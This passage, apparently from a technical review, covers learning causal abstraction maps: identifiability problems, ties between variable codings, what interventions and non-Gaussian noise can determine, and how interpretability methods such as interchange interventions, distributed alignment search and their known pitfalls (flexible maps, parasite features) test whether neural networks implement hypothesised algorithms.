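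Some systems have no such factors. In a chain of ten variables, each variable except the last affects only the next one, so the nine arrows need nine factors and the high-level model is hardly simpler than the original. With only three factors, the learner would have to leave out arrows or add false ones. The user must also choose the number of factors, and Saulus and colleagues leave the consequences of a wrong choice to future work.

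Saulus and colleagues' algorithm learns the graph and the functions by maximising the likelihood of low-level data from observations and interventions, with penalties for loops, missing anchors and too many arrows. They prove that, for sufficiently smooth functions, the abstraction error has an upper bound that depends linearly on the training objective, although the algorithm doesn't minimise that error directly.

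In simulations with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors, the average correlation between true and learned factors was 0.83 when at least one set of functions was linear. This is less impressive than it sounds because, in six of these settings, randomly rotating the true factors still gave correlations of 0.64 to 0.70, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 for the learned factors. The weakest learned result, 0.73 ± 0.13, is barely distinguishable from its rotated counterpart, 0.68 ± 0.09. When all functions were nonlinear, the correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that allows for nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

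Saulus and colleagues also trained five small neural networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6. They then looked for three factors in each network's 96 hidden neurons. On the nonlinear measure, the factors scored an average of 0.72 for related concepts, such as divisibility by 2 or the sum of the digits, and 0.07 for unrelated ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had a correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2.

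The evidence for the rest of the expected computation is weaker. The nonlinear score was only 0.55 for divisibility by 6, even though this is the network's output and should be easy to find near its last layer. The score for divisibility by 3 was 0.32. Saulus and colleagues note that a low score could mean the network uses another strategy. The scores also measure only association, and the researchers have yet to test whether changing a learned factor changes the network's answer as the high-level model predicts.

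## What the data can and cannot determine

Most of the methods so far return the map with the lowest error they can find. That map is the right one only if no other map does equally well. A map is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would rule out every other map, except those that differ from it in some harmless way, such as scale. Proofs of identifiability exist for a few methods, including dataRSE and targeted causal reduction with one linear cause, but only under strict conditions.

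### Three ways to fail

A learner can miss the right map because no consistent map exists, because several exist, or because the sample is too small. All three problems can occur in the example that Massidda and colleagues use for dataRSE, in which X_1, X_2 and X_3 all affect the treatment and the outcome. If the learner has to combine the three variables into one, no coefficients make the map consistent, and more data won't help. If it can use any number of variables, it can consistently either combine X_2 and X_3 or keep all three separate. Even a learner that is designed to choose the coarser grouping could miss it with a small sample, because the effects of X_2 and X_3 might not look proportional.

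These problems have different symptoms. If no consistent map exists, the lowest error stays above zero however large the sample, though a learner stuck at a local optimum produces the same symptom. If several consistent maps exist, different starting points lead to different maps with errors near zero. If the sample is too small, the best map changes from one sample to the next.

Adding interventions to the list can only rule maps out. This helps when several maps are consistent, but it can also leave none. In the smoking example, the map that drops tar is exact until do(Tar = 1) is added, which rules it out. Allowing more kinds of map, such as nonlinear ones, can only add consistent maps.

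A high-level model can also contain mistakes that don't show up when the inputs cover only a narrow range. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a system with two yes/no inputs that always agree. A high-level model matches the system on those inputs, even under interventions, but makes a wrong prediction once the inputs can differ.

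A high-level model can be consistent under every high-level intervention and still be a poor description. In another example from Massidda and colleagues, X_1 raises X_2 and X_3 by the same amount, and the map keeps Y_1 = X_1 and Y_2 = X_2 − X_3. The two effects cancel in Y_2, so the high-level model has no arrow between Y_1 and Y_2, and all its predictions are correct. Massidda and colleagues reject this model as unfaithful and hard to interpret, since it doesn't show that X_1 affects anything. They have to exclude it by assumption, because no data on Y_1 and Y_2 could be evidence against it.

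### A tie between two codings

The two lung cancer laboratories can illustrate the simplest kind of tie. Suppose that both models contain only Smoking and Cancer, and that at both levels the probability of cancer is 0.8 under do(Smoking = 1) and 0.2 under do(Smoking = 0). For the low-level do(Smoking = 1), the four candidate maps give:

| Candidate | P(high-level Cancer = 1), intervene then abstract | P(high-level Cancer = 1), abstract then intervene |
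| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep both codings | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Swap Smoking only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Swap Cancer only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Swap both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The other experiment gives the same table with 0.8 and 0.2 exchanged, so keeping both codings and swapping both of them each give zero error. Larger trials would only estimate the same two numbers more precisely. This tie occurs whenever the two probabilities add to 1. The original example has no tie because 0.42 and 0.14 add to 0.56.

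Observational data can show which coding is right if the share of smokers isn't one half. If 20% of people smoke in both the low-level and high-level data, swapping the codings turns 20% into 80%, which doesn't match. But if half of them smoke, 40% of people smoke and have cancer, 40% neither smoke nor have cancer, and each of the other two combinations accounts for 10%. Swapping both codings exchanges the two 40% groups with each other and the two 10% groups with each other, so the distribution stays the same. Only paired records, or someone who remembers the coding, could then settle the question.

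This way of breaking the tie also assumes that both laboratories sampled similar populations. If 20% of people smoke in the first laboratory's population and 80% in the second's, the map that swaps both codings fits the observational data perfectly, while the correct map doesn't.

A near-tie is almost as hard to resolve as an exact tie. With cancer probabilities of 0.79 and 0.22, swapping both codings means comparing 0.21 with 0.22 in one experiment and 0.78 with 0.79 in the other. Each laboratory would need about 13,500 patients per experiment for the 0.01 gap in either comparison to be twice its standard error.

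### A tie between infinitely many weights

With continuous variables, the number of tied maps can be infinite. Suppose that four low-level variables form two known pairs, that Y_1 depends on X_1 and X_2, and that Y_2 depends on X_3 and X_4. All variables are Gaussian with mean 0, and both covariance matrices are the identity, so every variable has variance 1 and none are correlated. If the columns of T must have unit length, each pair has one unknown angle. For the first pair,

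```
Y_1 = X_1 cos(θ) + X_2 sin(θ)
```

The variance of Y_1 is cos²(θ) + sin²(θ), which is 1 for every angle. The same holds for Y_2, and the two are uncorrelated whatever their angles, so every pair of angles reproduces the high-level distribution exactly.

Here there are three equations for two angles, but all three hold automatically, so counting equations would not have revealed this problem. The simulations that mapped 12 variables to 2, by contrast, clearly had too few equations for the unknown coefficients.

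In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that if two constructive abstractions use the same groups and merge the same low-level values, they differ only in how they label the high-level values. The two smoking maps differ in this way. The labels matter to a laboratory translating patient records, because the wrong ones would make every record wrong, but not to someone inventing the high-level variables, who can choose any labels.

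Abstraction maps with different angles θ usually merge different states. For example, the map merges states with equal X_1 at θ = 0° and states with equal X_2 at θ = 90°. Choosing the wrong angle therefore changes what Y_1 measures.

Data from a second environment would help. If X_2 had variance 4 there, the variance of Y_1 would determine the sizes of both coefficients but not their signs, which would leave four possible angles.

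Suppose omega matches do(X_1 = 1, X_2 = 0) with do(Y_1 = 0.6). Then cos(θ) = 0.6, so θ is about 53° or −53°. If omega also matches do(X_1 = 0, X_2 = 1) with do(Y_1 = 0.8), then sin(θ) = 0.8 and only 53° remains.

### How much of the map omega contains

Those last two steps didn't use any measurements. The numbers 0.6 and 0.8 are the coefficients of the map, and omega supplied them directly. The same happens in any constructive abstraction when an intervention fixes all the relevant variables of a high-level variable Y:

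```
omega( do(relevant variables = x) )  =  do( Y = tau_Y(x) )
```

tau_Y is the part of tau that computes Y, so every such entry in omega is one value of the map. If the map is linear and there are n relevant variables, n independent interventions determine all the coefficients of Y.

One way to find an entry of omega is to carry out the low-level intervention and have the second team measure Y on the same unit, which gives a paired sample. Otherwise, someone must already know how the intervened values correspond. A method that assumes omega therefore starts with information that its unpaired samples alone could not provide.

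COTA and DiRoCA both need omega, the map between interventions in the two models. In COTA's battery experiment, omega covers four of the six comma gaps in the low-level model, so the main unknown is how to translate the mass loading. In the smoking example, matching do(Smoking = 1) in the low-level model with do(Smoking = 1) in the high-level model determines how Smoking is coded and leaves two of the four candidate maps.

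The coding of Cancer then has to come from the data, which can determine it if smoking has an effect. With the coding of Smoking fixed, swapping the values of Cancer would match a probability of 0.2 with one of 0.8, so the swapped coding doesn't fit. But if the probability of cancer were 0.5 under both interventions, both codings would fit equally well. Omega therefore helps most with the variables that experimenters control, while the translation of outcomes has to be learned from the data.

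A weaker form of omega matches experiments on low-level Smoking to experiments on high-level Smoking, but doesn't match their values. The variable map already includes this correspondence, so the smoking tie remains. Studies that assume the stronger form would be easier to judge if they reported accuracy separately for the values omega doesn't cover.

Errors in omega can also cause errors in the map. If omega matched do(X_1 = 0, X_2 = 1) with do(Y_1 = 0.9) instead, no unit-length map would fit, because 0.6² + 0.9² = 1.17. Without the unit-length condition, a learner that saw only these two interventions would set the coefficient of X_2 to 0.9. The samples of Y_1 couldn't reveal the error, because the interventions fix Y_1 in both models.

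### What each method needs

The 2026 comparison by Massidda and colleagues classifies ten methods by the information they need. The following table adds omega and pairing, and one further method, from *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*:

| Method | Graphs needed | Low-level samples | High-level samples | Omega | Relevant variables | What it learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
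| Gradient descent on value maps | Both, with complete models | Computed from the model | Computed from the model | Follows from the map | Given | Value maps |
| COTA | Both | Observational and interventional | Observational and interventional, unpaired | Given | Not needed | Stochastic map |
| Abs-LiNGAM | None | Observational | Observational, paired | Follows from the map | Learned | Linear map and both models |
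| LinSEPAL and CLinSEPAL | None | Observational | Observational, unpaired | Not used | At least partly given | Linear map |
| Interventionally consistent surrogates | High-level structure | Interventional | None | Learned | Given, with tau | Omega and surrogate |
| Neural causal abstractions | High-level | Observational; interventional optional | None | Follows from the map | Given | High-level mechanisms and, in one version, value maps |
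| Targeted causal reduction | High-level | Observational and interventional | None | Learned | Given for the target | Causes, omega and effects |
| Unsupervised causal abstraction | Both | Observational and interventional | None | Learned | Learned | Linear map and high-level model |
| RSE | Low-level | None | None | Not used | Given for some variables | Remaining groups and high-level graph |
| dataRSE | Low-level | Observational | None | Not used | Given for some variables, with coefficients | Remaining map and high-level model |
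| Unsupervised factor discovery | None | Observational and interventional | None | Follows from the factors | Learned | Factors and both graphs |

Methods that need less information tend to rely on stronger assumptions, such as CLinSEPAL's known scale or the anchor variables in unsupervised factor discovery. The table does not list these assumptions.

The surrogates and neural causal abstractions address a different problem from the other methods, because the user supplies most or all of the map. For this case, *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* defines identifiability as a property of a causal question, for a fixed map. A map can therefore be identifiable when an effect is not, and vice versa.

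### Which groups interventions can separate

If experimenters can carry out only a few kinds of intervention, they may still be able to identify a coarse model. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, work out which coarse model the available interventions can identify. In their setting, hidden causal variables generate the observations, such as images, through an unknown smooth and invertible function. Each data point is a pair of observations of the same unit, one before and one after a random intervention, but the learner doesn't know which variables the intervention targeted.

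An intervention can change its targets and the variables they affect, directly or indirectly. Everything else stays exactly the same in both halves of the pair. In the paper's example, there are five hidden variables and three kinds of intervention:

| Variables targeted | Variables that can change | Variables that stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
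| 4 and 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Two variables belong to the same block if they appear on the same side in every row, so the blocks are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Li and colleagues prove that the data identify the causal model over these blocks, meaning that every model that produces the same pairs has this block model as an abstraction. With only the first two kinds of intervention, variable 5 would have stayed in a block with 1 and 2.

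Li and colleagues point out that a block can be identifiable without an intervention on it. In the example, nobody intervenes on variables 1 and 2, and interventions on 5 always include 4. However, k different sets of unchanged variables can separate at most 2^k blocks, so splitting 45 brain regions into 45 blocks would take at least six experiments.

A second theorem shows that the data can also identify individual variables inside a block. Interventions with the first two targets leave the same variables unchanged, and variable 3 is the only one they both target. If variable 3 takes real values, the data identify it up to a relabelling of its values, because its value after the intervention doesn't depend on anything before the intervention. The theorem doesn't identify the causal relation between variables 3 and 4.

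Both theorems assume continuous noise, smooth mechanisms and a causal graph that captures every independence between the hidden variables. The most demanding requirement is paired data. A simulator can rerun the same unit with the same noise, but a doctor can't observe the same patient with and without an intervention at the same moment. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists results that replace the pairs with other assumptions. One allows unpaired data with unknown intervention targets but requires a linear Gaussian model of the hidden variables and interventions on one variable at a time.

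### What remains uncertain inside a group

Knowing the blocks does not determine the map. For the block {3, 4}, someone still has to decide how to turn its values into one number, such as their sum. The coordinates inside a block may also be arbitrary, because two learning runs can represent the same block in different ways.

Zaghw and colleagues prove that any invertible change of coordinates within blocks preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, provided that tau and the interventions change with it. The change may also reorder the coordinates. Any other change destroys the grouping for at least one abstraction.

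One example of a harmful change of coordinates starts with two binary variables, X_1 and X_2. The new coordinates are Z_1, which records whether X_1 and X_2 differ, and Z_2 = X_2. In these coordinates, the intervention do(X_1 = 0) sets Z_1 equal to Z_2 instead of to a constant, and recovering X_1 requires both Z_1 and Z_2.

In the Gaussian example, rotating X_1 and X_2 together is harmless, although it changes θ. So if a neural network learned the two coordinates, θ has no meaning by itself. But if X_1 and X_2 are brain regions that a surgeon can stimulate separately, the coordinates are already fixed and θ matters.

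Zaghw and colleagues also moved interventions between autoencoders, neural networks that compress and then reconstruct data. They trained one reference network and ten others on synthetic data, and kept the four that reconstructed the data accurately. Edits they designed in the reference network had nearly the intended effect in those four, with normalised squared errors of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 in the reference network. To find the maps, however, they used examples with known high-level values and gave both networks the same observations, so they relied on paired data. They leave open the problem of recovering blocks, tau and omega from data.

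Identifiability also depends on whether researchers interpret their experiments correctly. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which the data identify a causal model up to the order and scale of its variables, yet the model isn't interventionally valid, which roughly means that it doesn't correctly describe what the available actions do. The paper concludes that identifiability implies this kind of validity only under additional assumptions.

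### Whether non-Gaussian noise can replace interventions

The infinite tie in the Gaussian example occurs because a sum of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so its variance describes its whole shape. Other distributions contain more information. Suppose X_1 and X_2 remain independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true map is still Y_1 = 0.6X_1 + 0.8X_2. The number of angles that reproduce the distribution of Y_1 depends on the shape of the noise:

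| Distributions, shifted and rescaled where necessary | Angles that fit |
| --- | --- |
| Both Gaussian | All |
| Both 1 or −1 with equal probability | 8 |
| Both exponential | 2 |
| X_1 exponential, X_2 the sum of two exponentials | 1 |

In the second row, Y_1 takes the values 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4 equally often. Changing the sign of either coefficient or swapping the two leaves this list unchanged, so eight maps fit. Exponential noise is skewed, so changing a sign would change the distribution, but swapping the coefficients would not. In the last row, the two variables have distributions of different shapes, and only the true map fits.

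Non-Gaussian noise can thus replace interventions for finding the coefficients of a linear map, at least with unlimited data from the same population at both levels. None of the ten methods in the 2026 comparison uses it this way. Abs-LiNGAM uses non-Gaussian noise to learn the graphs but needs paired samples to fit the map, while D'Acunto and colleagues fit the map to unpaired data using only covariances. Their later algorithm for Gaussian mixtures comes closer, since a mixture of Gaussians is usually not Gaussian itself.

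According to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Xie and colleagues (2020) identified the causal graph of hidden variables in linear non-Gaussian models. They used "pure children", observed variables that have only one hidden cause.

The approach would work best for small groups, because sums of many variables are nearly Gaussian. For a group of 100 independent exponential variables, the skewness of Y_1 is 0.20 with equal weights and 0.23 if half the variables have twice the weight of the others. The standard error of an estimated skewness is roughly √(6/n) for n samples, so it would take about 30,000 samples for the difference to reach two standard errors. A learner could also use other features of the distribution's shape, but these too become harder to detect as the group grows.

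Finding the map also doesn't show that it is consistent. Non-Gaussian data could reveal that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, even though no high-level model can give this sum a single effect on heart disease. A researcher could test consistency without experiments by learning the low-level model from the same data and checking the weight condition for linear abstractions, but this requires assuming linearity, independent noise and no hidden common causes.

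### Few benchmarks have a known map

Researchers can check a learned map directly only if they know the true one, and so far this has nearly always meant generating the data from that map. The simulations for Abs-LiNGAM and dataRSE do this, as do the brain study and the trading network of D'Acunto and colleagues. Such tests show whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold. Nobody knows the correct map for the battery data, so researchers judged the learned maps by their errors and predictions. A few physical systems, such as the masses on springs, make better tests because the correct summary of many pushes follows from known laws.

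A test used in causal representation learning could also be used in abstraction learning. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) uses a light tunnel, which is a real optical apparatus, and a simulator that can replace it. For one method, the researchers collected 10,000 images in each of six environments, using interventions that shifted the mean of the targeted variable. The method performed well on the simulated version. Testing a method on both versions helps distinguish faults in the algorithm from violations of its assumptions in the real apparatus.

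A similar benchmark for abstraction would need measurements at two levels with a known relation between them. For example, several sensors could each measure one colour of light while another measured the total, and experimenters could change each lamp separately. They could then withhold the pairing, omega or some of the interventions to test which of these a method needs to find the right weights.

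## Searching for causal variables inside neural networks

Unlike the battery groups and the lung cancer laboratories, researchers studying a trained neural network can read every internal value, change any of them exactly, and rerun the same input as often as they like. But they usually don't know how the network arrives at its answers. To find out, they can guess an algorithm, such as adding two numbers column by column and carrying the one, and test whether the network's internal states follow it.

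This is a case of learning an abstraction map. The network is the low-level model, and its variables are the activations of its neurons, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The algorithm is the high-level model, with a few variables such as "carry". The alignment between them is tau. Neither model has noise terms, so the input determines every other value. The two models share their inputs and outputs, so the only unknown part of tau is the map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's intermediate variables.

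### Interchange interventions

Researchers seldom know which numbers they would have to put into a hidden layer to represent "carry" or "no carry". An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying the numbers from another run:

1. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source.
2. Run the base again, but replace the part of the hidden state that supposedly represents the variable with its value from the source run.
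3. Run the algorithm on the base, with the variable set to its value for the source.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Suppose the base is 38 + 45, which has a carry, and the source is 21 + 16, which has none. Swapping the source's carry value into the base changes the algorithm's answer from 83 to 73. If the network also answers 73 after the corresponding swap, the alignment passes the test for this pair. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the alignment passes. One minus this accuracy is an abstraction error, averaged over pairs, that counts every wrong answer equally.

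### A rotation in two dimensions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the search for an alignment with a tiny network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

```
h_1 = 0.94 x_1 − 0.34 x_2
h_2 = 0.34 x_1 + 0.94 x_2
```

The network outputs "true" if h_1 + h_2 is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sums are 0, 0.60, 1.28 and 1.88, so the network's output is correct for all four. The algorithm stores the first input in V_1 and the second in V_2, and outputs "true" if both are 1.

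Although h_1 mixes the two inputs, matching it to V_1, the obvious choice, gives 94% accuracy because only one of the 16 possible pairs fails. That pair has the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying V_1 from the source makes the algorithm output "true". Copying h_1 makes the network output "false", because 0.60 from the source and 0.94 from the base add up to 1.54.

The hidden layer has rotated the input by 20 degrees. Rotating it back separates the inputs again:

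```
y_1 =  0.94 h_1 + 0.34 h_2 = x_1
y_2 = −0.34 h_1 + 0.94 h_2 = x_2
```

If the researcher swaps y_1 instead of h_1 and then returns to the original coordinates, the hidden state becomes (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". All 16 pairs pass this test.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation. It multiplies the hidden vector by an orthogonal matrix, swaps a chosen number of coordinates, and multiplies by the inverse. If the matrix T contains the directions of the swapped coordinates as its columns, the new hidden state is

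```
h_new = h_base + T T' (h_source − h_base)
```

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation while the network's own weights stay fixed. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the algorithm's answer after the swap. Accuracy would be useless as a loss because it changes in jumps. In the example, rotating back by any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees passes all 16 tests, so even a perfect score on every possible pair doesn't determine the exact rotation.

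DAS also leaves the value map implicit. It finds the relevant part of the hidden state but doesn't learn which values of the swapped coordinates mean "true" and which mean "false".

### From toy networks to language models

In their main test, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, which holds if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesised algorithm first checks each pair and then compares the results. With eight coordinates per variable, DAS reached 100% accuracy in the first of three layers, where a search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached 60%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than the 50% expected by chance. These accuracies come from the data used to train the rotation.

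A second test showed that a perfect score can be misleading. In a version of the language model BERT, DAS found a variable that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split this variable into two parts that represented the two words separately, with up to 98% accuracy. So the network had stored both words there, but not necessarily the relation between them. The same check did not split the variable in the equality network, which supports the view that this network computes whether the objects match.

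DAS requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns this number, by giving each variable's section of the rotated vector an adjustable soft boundary. The paper used this method to study how Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, determines whether a price lies between two numbers.

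Recent work has reduced the computation needed to find the right layer. In the multiple-choice experiment with Gemma-2-2B, for example, Chang and colleagues used optimal transport to choose the layers for DAS. The full search over all 26 layers reached 92% accuracy for the position of the correct answer and 87% for its letter.

They also repeated the equality task using transport alone, with no learned rotation. Selecting from the 48 original hidden neurons, they reached 99.3% accuracy in 4 seconds, while DAS reached 99.7% in 184 seconds. The network and inputs differed from those of 2023, but the result suggests that the earlier search over neurons did badly partly because it considered only neighbouring neurons. In a small recurrent network that adds binary numbers, the choice of coordinates mattered more. Transport reached 79% with the original coordinates and 94% with principal components,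 while DAS reached 99%.

### How the two literatures differ

Lorenz and Tull show that a single consistency equation covers both abstractions between ordinary causal models and the "distributed" abstractions that DAS looks for. The learning problems are still very different:

| | Two causal models of a system | A network and an algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventions | Few, often costly | Practically unlimited and exact |
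| Samples | Usually unpaired | The same input at both levels |
| What the loss compares | Distributions | The answer to each input |
| Form of the map | Discards detail | Invertible, followed by a choice of coordinates |
| High-level model | Usually given or learned from data | Proposed by the researcher |

Finding the right abstraction can require intervening on the network. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a network that reads three handwritten digits, each through a separate part that ends in a single yes/no unit. In all the available images, large digits are red and small ones are green, so an observer can't tell whether a unit responds to size or color. For any abstraction inferred from these images alone, however many there are, some network fits the same observations but the abstraction mispredicts at least 36% of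 the test interventions on it.

Comparing the answers to each input is stricter than comparing distributions. In the smoking example, a map that replaced each patient's diagnosis with a random one could have zero error because it kept the overall cancer rates. A network that gave the right share of "true" answers but to the wrong inputs would fail an interchange test. Similarly, the approximate abstractions of Beckers and colleagues match individual noise settings, which play the same role as inputs do here.

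The columns of T in the DAS formula have unit length and are perpendicular, like the columns of the maps that D'Acunto and colleagues learn between Gaussian models. But their loss compares covariance matrices, while DAS compares answers after interventions. DAS also depends on T only through the product TT', which stays the same if the swapped coordinates are rotated among themselves. This fits the result of Zaghw and colleagues that changing coordinates within a block is harmless. For D'Acunto and colleagues, such a rotation usually matters because it changes the values of high-level variables that are already defined and measured.

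An invertible change of basis keeps the information that an ordinary abstraction map discards. DAS needs this information because the network has to continue from a complete hidden state after the swap. The coordinates that don't belong to the variable keep their values from the base run.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Nothing in the definition of an abstraction requires the change of basis to be a rotation. Networks might encode some variables in curved or otherwise complicated ways, so it seems natural to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, the test becomes meaningless. Any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

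- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs lead to different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

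Roughly, the argument is that each input has its own hidden state, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from the state and compute the value of each variable in the algorithm. It stores this value in one set of coordinates and the rest of the information in another. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that usually corresponds to no real input. The map can send this combination back to any hidden state, including one that produces the algorithm's answer, which the third condition guarantees exists. The map therefore does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

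The theorem needs the last condition because the swap in this construction changes nothing when the base and the source have the same value, so the network's ordinary answer must then be right. Learned maps can probably avoid this requirement by storing extra details about the source among the swapped coordinates, so that nearly every swap changes the hidden state.

The experiments support this. Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality task with a rotation and with a reversible neural network, a flexible map that is easy to invert. Accuracy again fell sharply in the third layer with the rotation, but was close to perfect in all three layers with the flexible map. The apparent finding that the variables exist only in early layers therefore depended on the choice of map. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy.

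They then studied Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Only the larger models learn this task, but a flexible map with eight layers also aligned the algorithm with trained models that can't do it. For the 410-million-parameter model, the map reached nearly 100% accuracy at every stage of training, including before training began.

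Even the flexible maps stayed near 50% on the equality task for an algorithm that copies the first object. The researchers attribute this to a map that was still too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it.

A simple map can miss variables that the network uses, but allowing a more flexible one risks finding variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the map should be.

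### Restricting the map and testing generalisation

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would expect if the maps tracked the network's own computation. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes linear maps look more trustworthy but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the network itself.

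*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reviews the evidence for linear maps, which researchers have used to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. At the time, Geiger et al. knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do encode some sequences that way.

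In their main reply, they accept the theorem and agree that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tested, and a contrived map helps little with that. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, the explanation "compares each pair, then compares the results" predicts that the child will also succeed with arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle changed versions of a task, such as prices in another currency.

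Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. When the names in the test sentences were different from those in training, the flexible map failed. (Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem promises, but this is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object.)

The reply gives researchers something to measure, but it leaves open how different the test inputs should be. The flexible maps passed an ordinary held-out test and failed only when the names changed. Researchers therefore have to judge which test to use, rather than which map.

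Strict tests can be hard to pass even with rotations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports using Boundless DAS to search two versions of a language model for the carry in four-digit addition. The researchers trained on 1,024 pairs of problems, used another 256 to choose among candidate interventions, and tested the best ones on 64 new pairs. They built the pairs so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit. The intervention succeeded on one of the 64 new pairs (1.6%) in one version and eight (12.5%) in the other. The models may not represent the carry in one place, or the search may have missed it.

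Average accuracy can also hide where an alignment fails. An alignment with 80% accuracy might fail on a random fifth of all input pairs, or it might work perfectly for some inputs and badly for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) distinguishes these cases by swapping between all pairs of sampled inputs and looking for groups in which at least 98% of the swaps work. The hypothesised algorithm seems to apply within such a group and to need revision for the remaining inputs.

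Another possible response is to train for robustness, as *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* does. The paper trains a map against the worst nearby noise distribution. For a network, the counterpart would be the worst nearby distribution of inputs, such as sentences with unfamiliar names. Sutter and colleagues changed the names only at test time, so their experiment doesn't show whether training against such changes would have produced a better map.

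### Parasite features in linear maps

Restricting the map to linear functions is not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like one causal variable.

A simplified version of their example has a hidden state with two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and no later layer uses it. The second, n, determines the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Every sentence has a singular subject, so n = −1. Now consider this invertible linear map:

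```
z_1 = g
z_2 = n − g          so that   n = z_1 + z_2
```

For a sentence about a man, z_1 = −1 and z_2 = 0. Copying z_1 = 1 from a sentence about a woman changes n to 1, so the verb becomes plural. Copying z_1 = −1 into the sentence about a woman changes n from −1 to −3, so the verb stays singular. Gender has no effect on the network's choice of verb, but these swaps make it look as if men take singular verbs and women take plural ones.

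A rotation can't produce this illusion here, because swapping one rotated coordinate raises n by at most 1, which only brings it to the border at zero. If g took the values −2 and 2 instead, a rotation could raise n by 2 and would produce the same illusion. Whether rotations are safe therefore depends on how strongly the network encodes the irrelevant feature.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a misleading linear map exists if one direction separates the inputs by the feature, another controls the output, and the inputs within each group are similar enough along the first direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The researchers expect these conditions to be common because networks encode many features of their inputs.

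In the language model Pythia-1b, a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates made the subject's gender appear to control the number of the verb. This combined map is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. The rule is implausible, and the simplified example suggests an easy check. If the base and the source are both about women, the swap changes nothing and the verb stays singular, contrary to the rule.

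This check doesn't help with a plausible algorithm that gives correct answers on ordinary inputs. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit addition problems, but earlier researchers couldn't find its carry variable with rotations. The slightly more flexible map found one. To see what it had found, the researchers moved hidden states within the plane of the two coordinates. Problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. By contrast, in a comparable test of real subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

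Two further results suggest that the carry variable was an artefact. The researchers could connect the same difference between problems to changes other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would use. Removing both coordinates also lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The removal test alone is inconclusive, because the drop is larger than removing random coordinates would usually cause, and other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one.

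Makelov and colleagues had earlier described similar illusions that involve a normally inactive direction, and Wu and colleagues had replied that using directions that don't affect the later layers isn't necessarily a fault. In the new examples, the direction that controls the output can be active in normal use, which makes the illusion harder to detect.

### Swaps that create unnatural states

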